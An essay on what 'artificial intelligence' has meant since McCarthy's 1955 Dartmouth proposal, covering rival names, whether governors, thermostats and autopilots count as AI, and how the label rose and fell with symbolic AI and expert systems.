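# What "artificial intelligence" has meant since the 1950s, and whether the term is too vague to be useful

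## Where the name "artificial intelligence" came from and what it can refer to

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers both to machines that do things people normally need intelligence to do and to the branch of computer science that tries to build them. John McCarthy, then a mathematician at Dartmouth College, used the name in a 1955 grant proposal. People have since applied it to programs that prove theorems, chess machines, software that learns from examples, and chatbots. Some have also applied it to devices that predate the name, such as autopilots and steam engine governors. Critics complain that such a broad term conveys very little. Some want to reserve it for fewer systems, and others want to replace it with narrower names. Its defenders reply that it is about as useful as other broad terms.

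A good part of this quarrel comes from people using the term for different things. The sentence "AI is dangerous", for example, can be understood in at least four ways. If AI is a research field, the sentence is about an activity, like "virology is dangerous", and evaluating it means looking at what laboratories are attempting and how careful they are. If AI is a property that machines can have more or less of, the sentence is like "radioactivity is dangerous", and means that intelligence makes a machine hazardous no matter who built it or why. If the speaker means a single product, such as a chatbot that gave a relative bad advice about medication, the claim is easy to check by testing the chatbot, but it has no bearing on other products, such as spam filters. If the speaker means a hypothetical system that outdoes people at everything, the claim is a forecast, and today's products may be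 evidence for or against it, but inspecting them cannot settle it.

People who use "AI" to refer to different things can disagree about whether it is dangerous even if they agree on every fact. Similarly, "AI is about seventy years old" and "AI does not exist yet" can both be true, because the first can refer to the research field and the second to an imagined future system.

All four uses appear in print. McCarthy (1973), in *Outline of Debate Presentation*, defined AI as a field, "the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from applications". The etymology site Wordorigins, in its entry *artificial intelligence / AI* (2025), defines it as a property, a capacity of computers. The Folger Shakespeare Library's *Artificial Intelligence, 1588* lists several current senses, including an area of research and "a synecdoche for large language models", the text-predicting programs behind today's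 chatbots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* covers the imagined system, and separates the question of whether machines can think at all from the question of whether they can match or pass the human level. People who say that AI is still to come usually have the second question in mind.

### Vague, ambiguous and general

People who dislike the term "artificial intelligence" usually call it vague. Vagueness is one of several complaints they might be making, and philosophers of language distinguish these complaints because each needs a different fix.

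"Tall" is vague. A man of 1.95 metres is tall and a man of 1.55 metres is not, but there may be no answer for a man of 1.78 metres. Measuring him more precisely won't help, because the word has no exact cutoff. When people need a cutoff, they set one, as a fairground does with a minimum height for a ride.

"Bank" is ambiguous because it can mean the side of a river or a place that keeps money. A good test for ambiguity is to use the word once in both senses. For example, "the bank was muddy and charged me a fee" sounds like a joke. Ambiguity is different from vagueness, where the limits of a single meaning are unclear. Drawing a more precise boundary would not resolve the ambiguity of "bank", but saying which meaning is intended would.

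"Animal" is a general word. It has one meaning that covers both wasps and whales, though they have little in common, so "there is an animal in the kitchen" is true in either case. At worst, the sentence leaves out something the listener would like to know, and a narrower word fixes that. "Animal" is still the right word for a sentence about all animals.

The term "AI" is ambiguous, general and vague. It is ambiguous because it can refer to the field, the property, the product or the future system. These senses are related, unlike the two senses of "bank", so a closer comparison is "history", which names both the past and the study of the past. "Much of history is wrong" could therefore be a moral judgement or a complaint about historians. When "AI" refers to products, it is general, since it covers both a chess program and a chatbot. It is also vague in borderline cases such as the thermostat,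 which measures and corrects a room's temperature. People who know exactly how a thermostat works still disagree about whether it is AI.

An objection to the term "AI" can therefore be correct but prove less than the objector hopes. Chess programs and chatbots work on unrelated principles, which shows that "AI" is general, but so is "medicine", which covers aspirin and chemotherapy. The difficulty of deciding whether a thermostat counts as AI shows that the term is vague, but so are "adult" and "rich". Ambiguity seems the most harmful of the three, because it can spoil an argument without anyone noticing. "AI will cure cancer, this scheduling software is AI, so the hospital should buy it" is silly when written out, but the same argument might go unnoticed when spread over a forty-page strategy document.

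### The 1955 proposal

The short document that launched the name, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), is dated 31 August 1955. Its four signatories asked for support so that ten men could spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth. Marvin Minsky was a junior fellow at Harvard who had built a machine to simulate learning in nerve nets. McCarthy and Minsky signed with Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM, and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, the founder of information theory.

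They proposed to work from the conjecture that people could, in theory, describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, so exactly that "a machine can be made to simulate it". This claim is bold but also rather open. It depends entirely on exact description and doesn't commit anyone to a method. The word "simulate" also leaves open whether simulated intelligence is real intelligence. The four did not define intelligence, but they gave examples of what they wanted machines to do: use language, form abstract ideas, improve themselves, and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

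Seven problems followed:

1. Automatic computers. The four thought that the main obstacle was people's inability to write good programs, more than any shortage of speed or memory.
2. Programming a computer to use a language. They speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and rules of conjecture.
3. Neuron nets. How might one arrange a set of hypothetical nerve cells so that they form concepts? They credited earlier work by Walter Pitts, Warren McCulloch and others, and asked for more theory.
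4. The size of a calculation. If a machine can check answers, it can solve a problem by trying every possible answer, which is hopelessly slow. To say how slow, one needs a measure of complexity.
5. Self-improvement. A truly intelligent machine would probably work on itself, and some schemes for this already existed.
6. Abstractions. They wanted to classify the kinds of abstraction and find ways for machines to form them from sensory data.
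7. Randomness and creativity. Creative thinking might be competent thinking plus some randomness, with intuition to guide it.

These problems led in different directions. The second points towards programs that reason by explicit rules, which dominated the field for decades, and the third towards the neural networks that dominate it now. The fourth grew into computational complexity theory, which hardly anyone considers part of AI. Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* (2023), read the conjecture as typical of the logic-minded "classical" period but also found seeds of the statistical and neural approaches in the document. The term was therefore already broad when it entered the scientific record in 1955, and it has no narrower original meaning to return to.

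In the proposal, "artificial intelligence" is the thing being studied. The proposal calls for a "study of artificial intelligence" and refers to "the artificial intelligence problem". Three years later, the term was also being used for products. Wordorigins quotes a Michigan newspaper of April 1958 in which a forecaster promised readers' grandchildren "artificial intelligence machines" that would write letters, cook, clean houses and drive cars. By 1973, in the definition quoted above, McCarthy was using the term for the study itself.

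### The names it beat

The field could have taken several other names, and each would have defined it differently. The historian Margaret Boden lists the candidates discussed at the Dartmouth meeting: cybernetics, automata studies, complex information processing, machine intelligence and artificial intelligence. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi reprints her account and another historian's in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (2025). Artzi looked for something interesting or even nefarious in the term's origin and found little more than ordinary academic marketing.

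Cybernetics was the best known. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had popularised it with a 1948 book of that title. It stressed what animals and machines share, above all the ability to steer towards a goal by feedback, which means measuring the result of one action to correct the next. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *Conjoined Twins*, published in Communications of the ACM, that its founders first planned to call themselves the Teleological Society, from the Greek for purpose. Their conferences between 1946 and 1953 also focused on how brains relate to computers and whether machines could learn from their surroundings.

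"Automata studies" was a more sober name that suggested mathematics, specifically abstract machines, their possible states, and proofs about what they can and cannot do. Readers would not have expected a paper on learning to play checkers under that name, and researchers would not have used it when promising newspapers household robots such as a cook.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who worked at the RAND Corporation and at what became Carnegie Mellon University, used the name "complex information processing". They had the most to show in 1956, a program that proved theorems in logic. Their name emphasized what such a program does, and it fitted brains as well as computers without calling either intelligent. The phrase was in use before the Dartmouth summer began. The online bibliography *Herbert Simon, 1916–2001* lists a RAND report by the pair, "Current Developments in Complex Information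 Processing", dated 1 May 1956.

There was also a looser popular vocabulary of "thinking machines" and "giant brains," which Haigh discusses.

Edmund Berkeley's 1949 book on computers counted any device as a mechanical brain if it handled information, moved it from one part to another and had flexible control over the order of its operations. Readers could build one at home from relays, two light bulbs and a pair of paper tape readers. AI was a more modest idea because its founders, according to Haigh, counted only certain hard-to-program activities as thought, such as learning, forming concepts and using language. By that standard, an ordinary computer that Berkeley considered a brain was not thinking when it added up a payroll.

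### What McCarthy remembered

The proposal does not explain its title. We know McCarthy's reasons only from his own interviews and essays, which date from about twenty to fifty years later.

The story McCarthy told most often begins in 1952, when he and Shannon started inviting papers for a collection. McCarthy hoped for work on intelligent machines, but Shannon wanted a modest title, which ruled out any hint of machine intelligence. The collection appeared in 1956 as *Automata Studies*, and most of its papers were about automata in the narrow mathematical sense. In *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), McCarthy recalled finding many of them "pedestrian", so when the summer project needed a name he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006) repeats the phrase almost word for word.

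This account has some support. The collection exists and is as mathematical as he said. Pamela McCorduck, the other historian whom Artzi reprints, interviewed the people involved for her book *Machines Who Think* and tells the same story, in which Shannon objected that the alternatives were too flashy.

McCarthy (1989) gives the other reason in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, his critical review of a collection of essays on the field by philosophers and social scientists. Responding to one contributor's account of the intellectual influences on the Dartmouth group, he wrote that many of these had influenced him only negatively, and that he had invented the term partly "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought cybernetics' "concentration on analog feedback" was misguided. Analog devices work with continuously varying quantities such as voltages, while McCarthy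 had come to believe that the way forward was to write programs for digital computers. He also wanted to avoid having either to accept Wiener "as a guru" or to argue with him.

McCarthy wrote this passage, from his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, more than thirty years after the event. Among the files from the Stanford computer he worked on, a draft of the review is dated 25 July 1988, and the file quoted here is dated 30 June 1989. The June 2000 timestamp on his web copy is only the date it was converted into a web page.

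The motive McCarthy gave is plausible, and he had no obvious reason to make it up. But he gave it during a dispute about who had influenced whom, and no second witness supports him, whereas McCorduck's interviews support the story about the book. His account is also a poor guide to what the proposal left out. Neuron nets, the third problem on its list, came straight from cybernetics, and Pitts and McCulloch, whom the four credited, were central to that movement. AI and cybernetics became firmly separated only in the 1960s, when AI's leaders began to exclude topics they had inherited.

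In a 2018 essay excerpted in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan pointed out that Wiener's programme relied on statistics, pattern recognition and control theory, while McCarthy's relied on logic. Wiener's agenda, Jordan wrote, now dominates "under the banner of McCarthy's terminology".

McCarthy sometimes misremembered details. In 1987 he recalled asking the Rockefeller Foundation for $15,000, but according to Liberman, the proposal requested $13,500. He dated his own arrival at Dartmouth to February 1955 in one essay and to 1954 in the other. These discrepancies don't directly concern his motives, but they are a reason to rely on the 1955 text wherever it addresses the question. In his last long interview on the subject, the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he said of the name only that he "had to call it something".

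### Was the phrase new?

In the same interview, McCarthy said he had a vague feeling that he had heard the phrase before, but he had never managed to trace it. He had made similar remarks in 1987 and to McCorduck.

The words had appeared together before. The Folger article concerns John Harvey, an English physician and astrologer who asked in 1588 whether a divine mystery could be "imitated by any naturall or artificiall intelligence". Liberman found several later examples, including a 1792 commentary on Euclid, where the phrase means something like expert understanding, and a 1907 book on the aristocracy, where it means a sort of unnatural cunning. These uses are coincidental and don't refer to machines.

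The *Oxford English Dictionary*'s earliest citation for the modern sense was long the Dartmouth proposal, supplied by Fred Shapiro, who edits *The Yale Book of Quotations*. Shapiro (2022), in *Antedating of "Artificial Intelligence"*, wrote that he had tried so hard to find an earlier one, without success, that he thought the search probably hopeless. By then he and others had at least found a science-fiction example, a 1951 novella by Edmond Hamilton with a metal giant who has "an artificial intelligence equal to the human". In January 2026 he found a better one. Shapiro (2026), in *Antedating of "Artificial Intelligence"*, quotes the trade magazine *Paper Industry and Paper World* for January 1947, which reported that "research into artificial intelligence" had produced a machine named Ace that "possesses memory, and judgement, and choice". Ace was the Automatic Computing Engine, Alan Turing's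 design for a computer in London, which had not yet been built.

So McCarthy did not invent the phrase, even in something close to its modern sense. His feeling of having heard it somewhere could easily be right. He seems unlikely to have read it in a magazine for paper manufacturers, but a new expression is also unlikely to start there, and the magazine's writer may well have picked it up from general press coverage of Turing's machine. McCarthy did attach the phrase to a field. Liberman noticed that the four used it in 1955 without quotation marks or any other sign that it was new, and suggested that it was already common in conversation or that they thought its meaning obvious. But Minsky still put the phrase in quotation marks in the opening sentence of *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey he submitted in October 1960, which counts against the first suggestion.

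### The people who disliked it

The Dartmouth workshop used the name "artificial intelligence", but McCorduck writes that many attendees objected to it and that some still did when she interviewed them.

Newell and Simon were the most important researchers to resist the name "artificial intelligence". According to McCarthy, they kept using "complex information processing" for some years. He added that the organisations that resisted longest had not contributed much to the subject, which is hard to reconcile with his description of Newell and Simon as the stars of the Dartmouth summer.

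In a note in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), Simon said he was not responsible for the phrase "artificial intelligence", which he thought somebody had coined at MIT, and that his own group had preferred "complex information processing" and "simulation of cognitive processes". The second of these reflects a difference in aims. Half of Newell and Simon's work was the study of how people think, which the name "artificial intelligence" left out. At Dartmouth they compared their program's output with records of students working on the same kind of problem. McCarthy wanted machines that could do the tasks, and cared about human behaviour mainly as a source of hints.

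Some histories also list Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote a checkers program that learned from its own games, among those who doubted the name. If he had doubts, he got over them fairly soon, since in 1962 he published a survey of the field titled "Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation". Samuel (1983), in *A.I. Where It Has Been and Where It Is Going*, recalled that survey and credited McCarthy with the name as a matter of course.

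Simon worried mainly that "artificial" can mean fake as well as man-made, so an opponent could always pretend it meant fake. He admitted that his own alternative had the same problem, because the dictionary also allows "simulate" to mean counterfeit or pretend. In the passage, which the blog Man Without Qualities reproduces, he concluded that the phrase "seems to be here to stay", that it might be easier to clean up than to get rid of, and that in time it would be idiomatic enough to stop attracting "cheap rhetoric". The blog dates this to 1996, the year of the book's third edition, but the remark reads as if it comes from the first edition of 1969, when the name was fourteen years old and its survival was still uncertain.

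## Whether governors, thermostats and autopilots count as AI

Once the term "artificial intelligence" had caught on, people could also apply it to machines built long before 1955. The usual candidates are control systems, which keep a process at or near a set target. A governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed, a thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature, and an autopilot keeps an aircraft on course. All three rely on feedback, and none needs a computer. Whether they count as AI depends partly on who has used the term for them and partly on what a machine needs to qualify. The answer has some practical importance because legislators who write rules for AI must decide whether the rules cover devices such as boiler controls.

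### How a governor works

A steam engine slows down when the machines it drives work harder and speeds up when they stand idle. Changes in boiler pressure also affect its speed. Around 1788 James Watt added a centrifugal governor, a device that millers already used in windmills, to keep the speed steady.

*The Watt Governor* (Leine, 2004) describes how the governor works. The engine's shaft turns an upright spindle that carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at its end. If a worker disconnects a loom and the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and upwards. The arms connect to the throttle valve in the steam pipe and close it a little as they rise, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. If it slows too much, the balls sink, the valve opens and the speed recovers.

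To a good approximation, the governor follows what engineers call a proportional rule:

u = u0 + K(r − y)

Here y is the engine's speed, r is the target speed and u is how far the valve is open. The valve's opening at the target speed is u0, and K is how much further it opens for each revolution per minute (rpm) the engine falls short. The machine doesn't store any of these numbers. They depend on the weight of the balls, the length of the arms and the shape of the linkage.

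Some made-up figures show what the rule achieves. Take an engine whose speed settles at y = 10u − d, where d is the drag of its load, and let u0 = 10 and r = 100. With no load the engine runs at 100 rpm. Now add a load of d = 20. Without a governor the valve stays at 10, and the engine falls to 10 × 10 − 20 = 80 rpm. With a governor and K = 0.4, the valve depends on the speed while the speed depends on the valve, so both equations must hold at once:

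y = 10[10 + 0.4(100 − y)] − 20 = 480 − 4y

That gives 5y = 480, so the engine holds 96 rpm, with the valve open to 11.6.

The governor cuts the loss from 20 rpm to 4 but can't eliminate it, because the valve opens further only while the engine is running slow. If the speed went back to 100, the valve would go back to 10 and the engine would slow down again. For this engine the remaining error is d/(1 + 10K), so a larger K leaves a smaller error. K = 2 should leave less than 1 rpm.

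Engineers can't simply pick an enormous K, though, because engines take time to respond. Suppose that the valve adjusts once a second, and that in each second the engine covers a tenth of the gap between its present speed and the speed it would eventually settle at. After the load comes on, the speeds in rpm are:

| Seconds | No governor | K = 0.4 | K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
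| 1 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| 2 | 96.2 | 97 | 100.2 |
| 3 | 94.6 | 96.5 | 97.8 |
| 4 | 93.1 | 96.3 | 100.4 |
| 5 | 91.8 | 96.1 | 97.5 |

The columns are the same after one second because the valve cannot correct an error before there is one. After that, the engine with K = 0.4 settles towards 96. With K = 2, each correction overshoots and the swings get bigger. *From Conventional to Intelligent Control* recounts that real governors also began to oscillate when engineers demanded more of them than Watt's day had required, and that intuition was no longer enough to fix them.

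### Autopilots

The first gyroscopic autopilot, which the American inventor Elmer Sperry's company developed in 1912, is also a feedback device. A spinning gyroscope tends to keep pointing the same way when the aircraft tilts or turns, so the angle between them shows how far the aircraft has strayed. Sperry's device used that angle to drive hydraulic controls, which moved the rudder and the elevators (the hinged surfaces that turn the nose sideways and up or down) until the aircraft came back into line. It could hold an aircraft straight and level on a compass course. Sperry's son Lawrence demonstrated it at a 1914 safety contest in Paris by flying with his hands off the controls.

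A modern airliner's autopilot is software that gets the aircraft's position from an inertial guidance system, which calculates it from the aircraft's measured movements. Small errors accumulate over a long flight, so the software corrects the estimate with satellite and radio signals, usually using a Kalman filter, which gives more weight to more reliable measurements. The software also follows a stored route and has different targets for the climb, cruise, approach and landing phases.

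The Sperry autopilot held one setting, while a modern autopilot continually estimates the aircraft's position and changes its own settings during the flight. Neither learns to fly. Engineers decide in advance how a modern autopilot will respond and then test it thoroughly.

### Who has called them AI

The makers of these devices didn't count them as AI. Watt and Sperry worked before the term was in use, and their contemporaries described such devices in mechanical language. In his 1868 paper *On Governors*, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell defined a governor as a part of a machine that keeps the machine's velocity "nearly uniform" when the driving power or the resistance varies. He didn't mention intelligence or minds.

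Journalists and pilots were less strict. In December 1930 *Popular Mechanics* ran an article headlined "Robot Air Pilot Keeps Plane on True Course", and pilots called the autopilot George. Some headline writer might well have used "artificial intelligence" if the phrase had been common then. When the phrase did begin to appear, writers seem to have attached it to computers. In 1947 a trade magazine linked it to Turing's Ace, which had not yet been built. That same year a US Air Force C-53 crossed the Atlantic entirely under autopilot, including takeoff and landing, yet there is no sign that anyone called the autopilot an artificial intelligence.

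Engineers mostly did not call these devices artificial intelligence, even after the term appeared in 1955. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* traces the development of feedback from ancient water clocks through steam engines to ship steering and autopilots. A survey of learning systems by C. Richard Johnson and colleagues at Stanford treats adaptive control, pattern recognition and AI as three distinct approaches to machine learning. Kokar, Antsaklis and colleagues wrote up a late-1980s panel on control and machine learning, which traced one of the roots of machine learning to cybernetics and adaptive control but described machine learning's objectives as different from those of control engineering.

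Some later writers list feedback devices as forerunners of AI. One popular timeline of AI includes a water clock that Ctesibius built in the third century BC, as the first feedback mechanism, but omits Watt's governor and Sperry's autopilot. Calling a device a forerunner of AI does not mean it is AI, just as a history of aviation can begin with kites without implying that a kite is an aeroplane.

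Explicit statements that a governor or an autopilot "is AI" are therefore rare, and contemporary ones are almost nonexistent. The closest in the technical literature are two remarks about thermostats, one by McCarthy in 1979 and one by a committee of control engineers in 1993, and neither uses the term.

### The argument for including them

The strongest reason to count these devices as AI is how AI researchers define their subject. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the field's standard textbook, build it around agents. *Autonomy in AI Systems* (Walsh, Mahesh and Trumbach, 2021) gives Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent as anything one can regard as sensing its surroundings and acting on them through actuators, the parts that carry out its actions.

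A governor easily meets this definition. Its pair of balls is the sensor, its valve is the actuator, and its target speed is built into the linkage. A chess program also takes in a position, compares possible continuations with the goal of winning, and makes a move. If sensing, comparing with a goal and acting are what make something AI, a governor differs from a chess program only in how much of this it does. Defenders of a broad term extend this reasoning to argue that intelligence comes in degrees.

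Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent covers even very simple devices. The float in a toilet cistern fits it, because it senses the water level and shuts off the supply when the tank is full, but few people would call it AI. Russell and Norvig remarked that many engineering systems could pass for agents, and placed AI at the end of the range where the machine has significant computing resources and the task calls for nontrivial decisions. On their account a thermostat is an agent but not AI, a distinction that is lost when people quote only the definition.

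In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), McCarthy wrote that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs". His example was a thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too hot, and otherwise does nothing. He credited it with exactly three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He added that it has no opinion about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo, and that it doesn't believe that it believes anything.

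McCarthy thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine, even one that everybody understands, when doing so gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He thought it useful when it helps people predict or repair the machine. For an ascription to be good, the beliefs should change sensibly with what the machine observes and be reasonably consistent, and the machine should act in ways that would achieve its goals if the beliefs were true. He also preferred to ascribe as few beliefs as possible, which rules out ascribing any to stones. A thermostat meets these tests, although it does no reasoning.

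McCarthy's best example came from his own house, which had a thermostat on each floor and another on the furnace. When the upstairs grew too hot, he asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken. A valve had stuck, so the controls could not turn off the hot water. The vocabulary of belief was useful here because it distinguished a device with wrong information from one that had the right information but could not act on it. McCarthy wanted to keep using it even for a thermostat with cut wires, because a repairer would want to know that the thermostat still registered the cold.

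He admitted that ascribing beliefs to the thermostat was "of modest intellectual benefit" and that he used the example "partly as a provocation" to people who thought such talk sloppy. He thought the main benefit would come with machines whose workings people understand only partly. But he pointed out that a description in terms of beliefs fits all thermostats, however they measure temperature, whereas a description of the mechanism fits only one kind.

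The philosopher John Searle treated the idea that thermostats have beliefs as a joke. In a passage from *Minds, Brains, and Science*, which Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints, he called it his favourite exaggerated claim for the digital computer. He recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and admiring his courage when he listed three. The two men were partly arguing about different claims. Searle heard a claim about what goes on inside a thermostat, while McCarthy meant that describing it as having beliefs is accurate and sometimes useful. McCarthy denied that the thermostat understands the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence we use to state its belief belongs to our language and not to the device.

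McCarthy's argument shows that people can sensibly say a very simple machine has beliefs. It doesn't show that thermostats are AI, because he didn't argue that having beliefs makes a machine artificially intelligent.

### The argument for excluding them

The most common objection to calling these devices AI is that they don't learn. Apart from the effects of wear, a governor always responds to a given speed in the same way. Wheeler's *Autonomy* describes the philosopher Margaret Boden's account, in which a machine is more autonomous the more its past experience shapes its behaviour, the more it generates its own mechanisms, and the more it can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. Wheeler mentions the Watt governor as an example of control, but it has none of these three features to any degree.

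Using learning as the test for AI doesn't match how people have used the term. Expert systems, which apply rules gathered from human specialists, are a standard example of AI, but Walsh and colleagues point out that they do not learn by default. The test would also count some control systems as AI, since an adaptive controller adjusts its own settings based on results.

That each device does one fixed task is a weak reason to exclude it, because a chess machine does one fixed task too. The difficulty of the task seems to matter more. A one-line proportional rule describes everything a governor will ever do, but nobody could describe a chess program's play so briefly. This criterion is close to Russell and Norvig's requirement of nontrivial decisions, and it seems to me the most defensible ground for leaving out governors and simple thermostats.

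The modern autopilot is a borderline case because it has plenty of computing power, but its designers have already made most of its decisions.

The philosophically interesting objection is that a governor contains no representations, meaning inner states that stand in for things outside the device. The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous among philosophers in a 1995 paper that contrasted it with an imaginary computerised rival. Wheeler (1993), in *Explaining the Behaviour of Springs, Pendulums, and Cognizers*, who worked from a 1992 version of the argument, gives the rival's procedure:

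1. Measure the speed of the flywheel, the heavy wheel that the engine turns.
2. Compare it with the desired speed.
3. If they differ, measure the steam pressure, calculate how much it should change, calculate how far to move the valve, and move it.
4. Go back to the start.

The computerised governor would need a speed meter, a pressure meter, parts that calculate, a part that moves the valve, and something to keep the steps in order. These parts would pass one another numbers that stand for speeds and pressures. Watt's governor has no such numbers or steps. The balls rise, the valve closes and the engine slows at the same time.

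Van Gelder thought it tempting but misleading to say that the angle of the arms represents the speed. The angle also controls the speed through the valve, so each is a cause and an effect of the other. The angle matches the speed only when both are steady, and a governor matters most when they are not. He thought the mathematics of two systems continuously influencing each other described the relationship better than the word "representation" could, and he added that standard explanations of the governor never use the word.

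In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998), the philosopher William Bechtel replied that what matters is whether an explanation relies on one thing standing in for another, even if engineers don't use the word "representation", and that van Gelder's own explanation does. The flywheel, the arms and the valve work on different physical principles, and the valve responds to the flywheel's speed only through the angle of the arms. We can't understand why the governor works without seeing that the angle carries information about the speed.

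Bechtel seems right if representing something means only carrying information that another part uses. But then the float in the cistern represents the water level, and the objection no longer excludes anything. If representation requires symbols that a machine can calculate with, the governor has none, and the objection works. But then, oddly, a thermostat with a chip that calculates u = u0 + K(r − y) would pass the test, while a mechanical thermostat that behaved identically would fail.

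Van Gelder was arguing against the view that thinking is computation, not for excluding governors from AI. He offered the governor as a better model for theories of the mind. If he was right, a lack of representations is no reason to exclude a device, since much human thinking may lack them too. Anyone who uses his contrast to exclude governors has to add the assumption he rejected, that intelligence consists in computing with representations.

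### Intelligent control

McCarthy had wanted to keep AI separate from cybernetics, but some control engineers wanted to bring the two together. K. S. Fu of Purdue University named the combination "intelligent control". The subtitle of Fu (1971), *Learning control systems and intelligent control systems*, describes it as an intersection of AI and automatic control. The paper reviews systems controlled by a person, systems controlled jointly by a person and a machine, and autonomous robots. The word "intersection" implies that a good deal of automatic control lies outside AI, which would include ordinary governors.

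*Intelligent Learning Control* quotes Fu as explaining that "adaptive" and "learning" describe how a system behaves, whereas "feedback" and "self-organizing" describe how it is built. He said that a "terminology war" was still going on and declined to join it. His distinction is useful for the older devices. Everyone agrees that a governor is a feedback device, because that depends on how it is built. People disagree over the word "intelligent". Most use it to describe behaviour, but some, including the classical theorists whom van Gelder opposed, tie it to a particular kind of internal process.

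Two decades later, engineers on a task force led by Panos Antsaklis tried to define intelligent control in a report for the IEEE Control Systems Society, *Defining Intelligent Control* (1993). The task force used "conventional control" for systems that engineers can describe mainly with differential equations, such as governors. Intelligent control included conventional control and added planning, learning, fault diagnosis and the ability to cope with great uncertainty. In a steel mill, for instance, conventional controllers keep the rollers turning at set speeds. An intelligent control system would also detect faults and choose the speeds based on the orders, the maintenance schedule and the available machines.

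The task force began by broadly defining an intelligent system as one that can act appropriately in an uncertain environment. It conceded that by this definition "even a thermostat may be considered to be an intelligent system", though one of low intelligence, and noted that people usually reserve the word for systems with much more. This concession is the clearest statement by control engineers that a thermostat might qualify.

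They also wrote that "intelligent control" was a catchy term that some people had "abused and misused", as others had "optimal" and, more seriously, "democracy". They didn't expect the label to last. The "modern control" of the 1960s had already become "conventional control", and they thought engineers might soon call intelligent control simply "control".

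## What researchers and companies called AI from 1956 to 2026

The control engineers of 1993 expected "intelligent control" to become plain "control" in time. Computer scientists had already seen this happen with AI. Since 1956 they have used the name for programs that reason by rules, learn from examples or hold conversations, and have stopped using it for things that worked well. Some of these changes followed the technology, while others had more to do with money and what the name was worth at the time.

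### Programs that reason with symbols

From the 1960s to the early 1980s, the field's leading researchers mostly used "AI" to mean symbolic AI, which applies explicit rules to symbols. The programmer describes a starting situation, a goal and the permitted steps, and the program searches for a sequence of steps that reaches the goal. Newell and Simon's theorem prover worked roughly this way. In the slides for his talk *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, the historian Thomas Haigh quotes Simon announcing in early 1956 that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas.

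Such searches grow quickly. With ten possible steps at each point, a six-step plan requires checking up to a million sequences, and a twelve-step plan up to a trillion. Minsky's students at MIT therefore worked on tiny simulated worlds. The most famous result was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his 1971 thesis. It simulated a table of coloured blocks and a robot arm, and could answer typed questions such as whether any block was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than whatever it stood on. Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the well-known sample dialogue and that the program never worked reliably, even with blocks (Haigh, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, 2024).

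Neural networks dropped out of AI in these years, though they were on the Dartmouth list. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the Perceptron, which fed a 400-pixel camera image through 512 weights to eight outputs. Training adjusted the weights until the outputs fitted the examples. Rosenblatt was at first as prominent as McCarthy, Minsky, Newell and Simon, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* (2024). In 1969 a book by Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how few patterns a network with a single layer of weights can recognise. By the early 1980s the main textbooks had nothing on neural networks, apart from two sentences in Elaine Rich's explaining why she left them out.

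MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon gained most from this narrower meaning. Haigh found seven AI textbooks published from 1971 to 1977, and all eight authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford. Students elsewhere learned what AI was from those books. Haigh disputes the claim in popular histories that AI slumped in the 1970s after Britain's critical Lighthill report of 1973. The AI group of the main American computing society grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978.

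### Expert systems

During the 1970s many researchers concluded that knowledge mattered more than reasoning methods, and they began to build expert systems. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote down candidate rules and ran them on test cases. When the program got a case wrong, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind the mistake and asked the specialist what to change.

The best-known commercial example was XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' computer orders into lists of parts that would work together. A rule might add a controller to an order that included a certain disk drive but no controller for it. The first version had 480 rules. DEC claimed that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

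Many people profited from the expert systems boom. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, who led the early work, cofounded three companies, and researchers from MIT started two that sold expensive workstations designed for AI software. Feigenbaum also brought in public money by persuading American politicians that Japan's Fifth Generation computing project threatened their country's industry. Even during the boom, promoters often preferred the term "expert system" because it was less controversial than "artificial intelligence". By the late 1980s the two terms were equally common in print.

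The customers did less well, because companies that bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain the rules. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. At a 1984 conference panel, Drew McDermott of Yale had described what would happen if the boom collapsed. Startups would fail, funders would withdraw, and everyone would hurriedly change "the names of their research projects to something else".

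### The years when the name was a liability

By the end of the decade, most of McDermott's scenario had come true. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. In Google's collection of English books, mentions of AI in 2010 were less than a third as frequent as at their height, and were still falling.

Much of the technology survived under other names. In the 1980s, people used "expert system" for almost anything that automated a complicated process with coded rules. In the 1990s, Haigh writes, the software industry sold the same basic idea as "business logic". An insurer's program for deciding claims could therefore lose the AI label without any change to its code.

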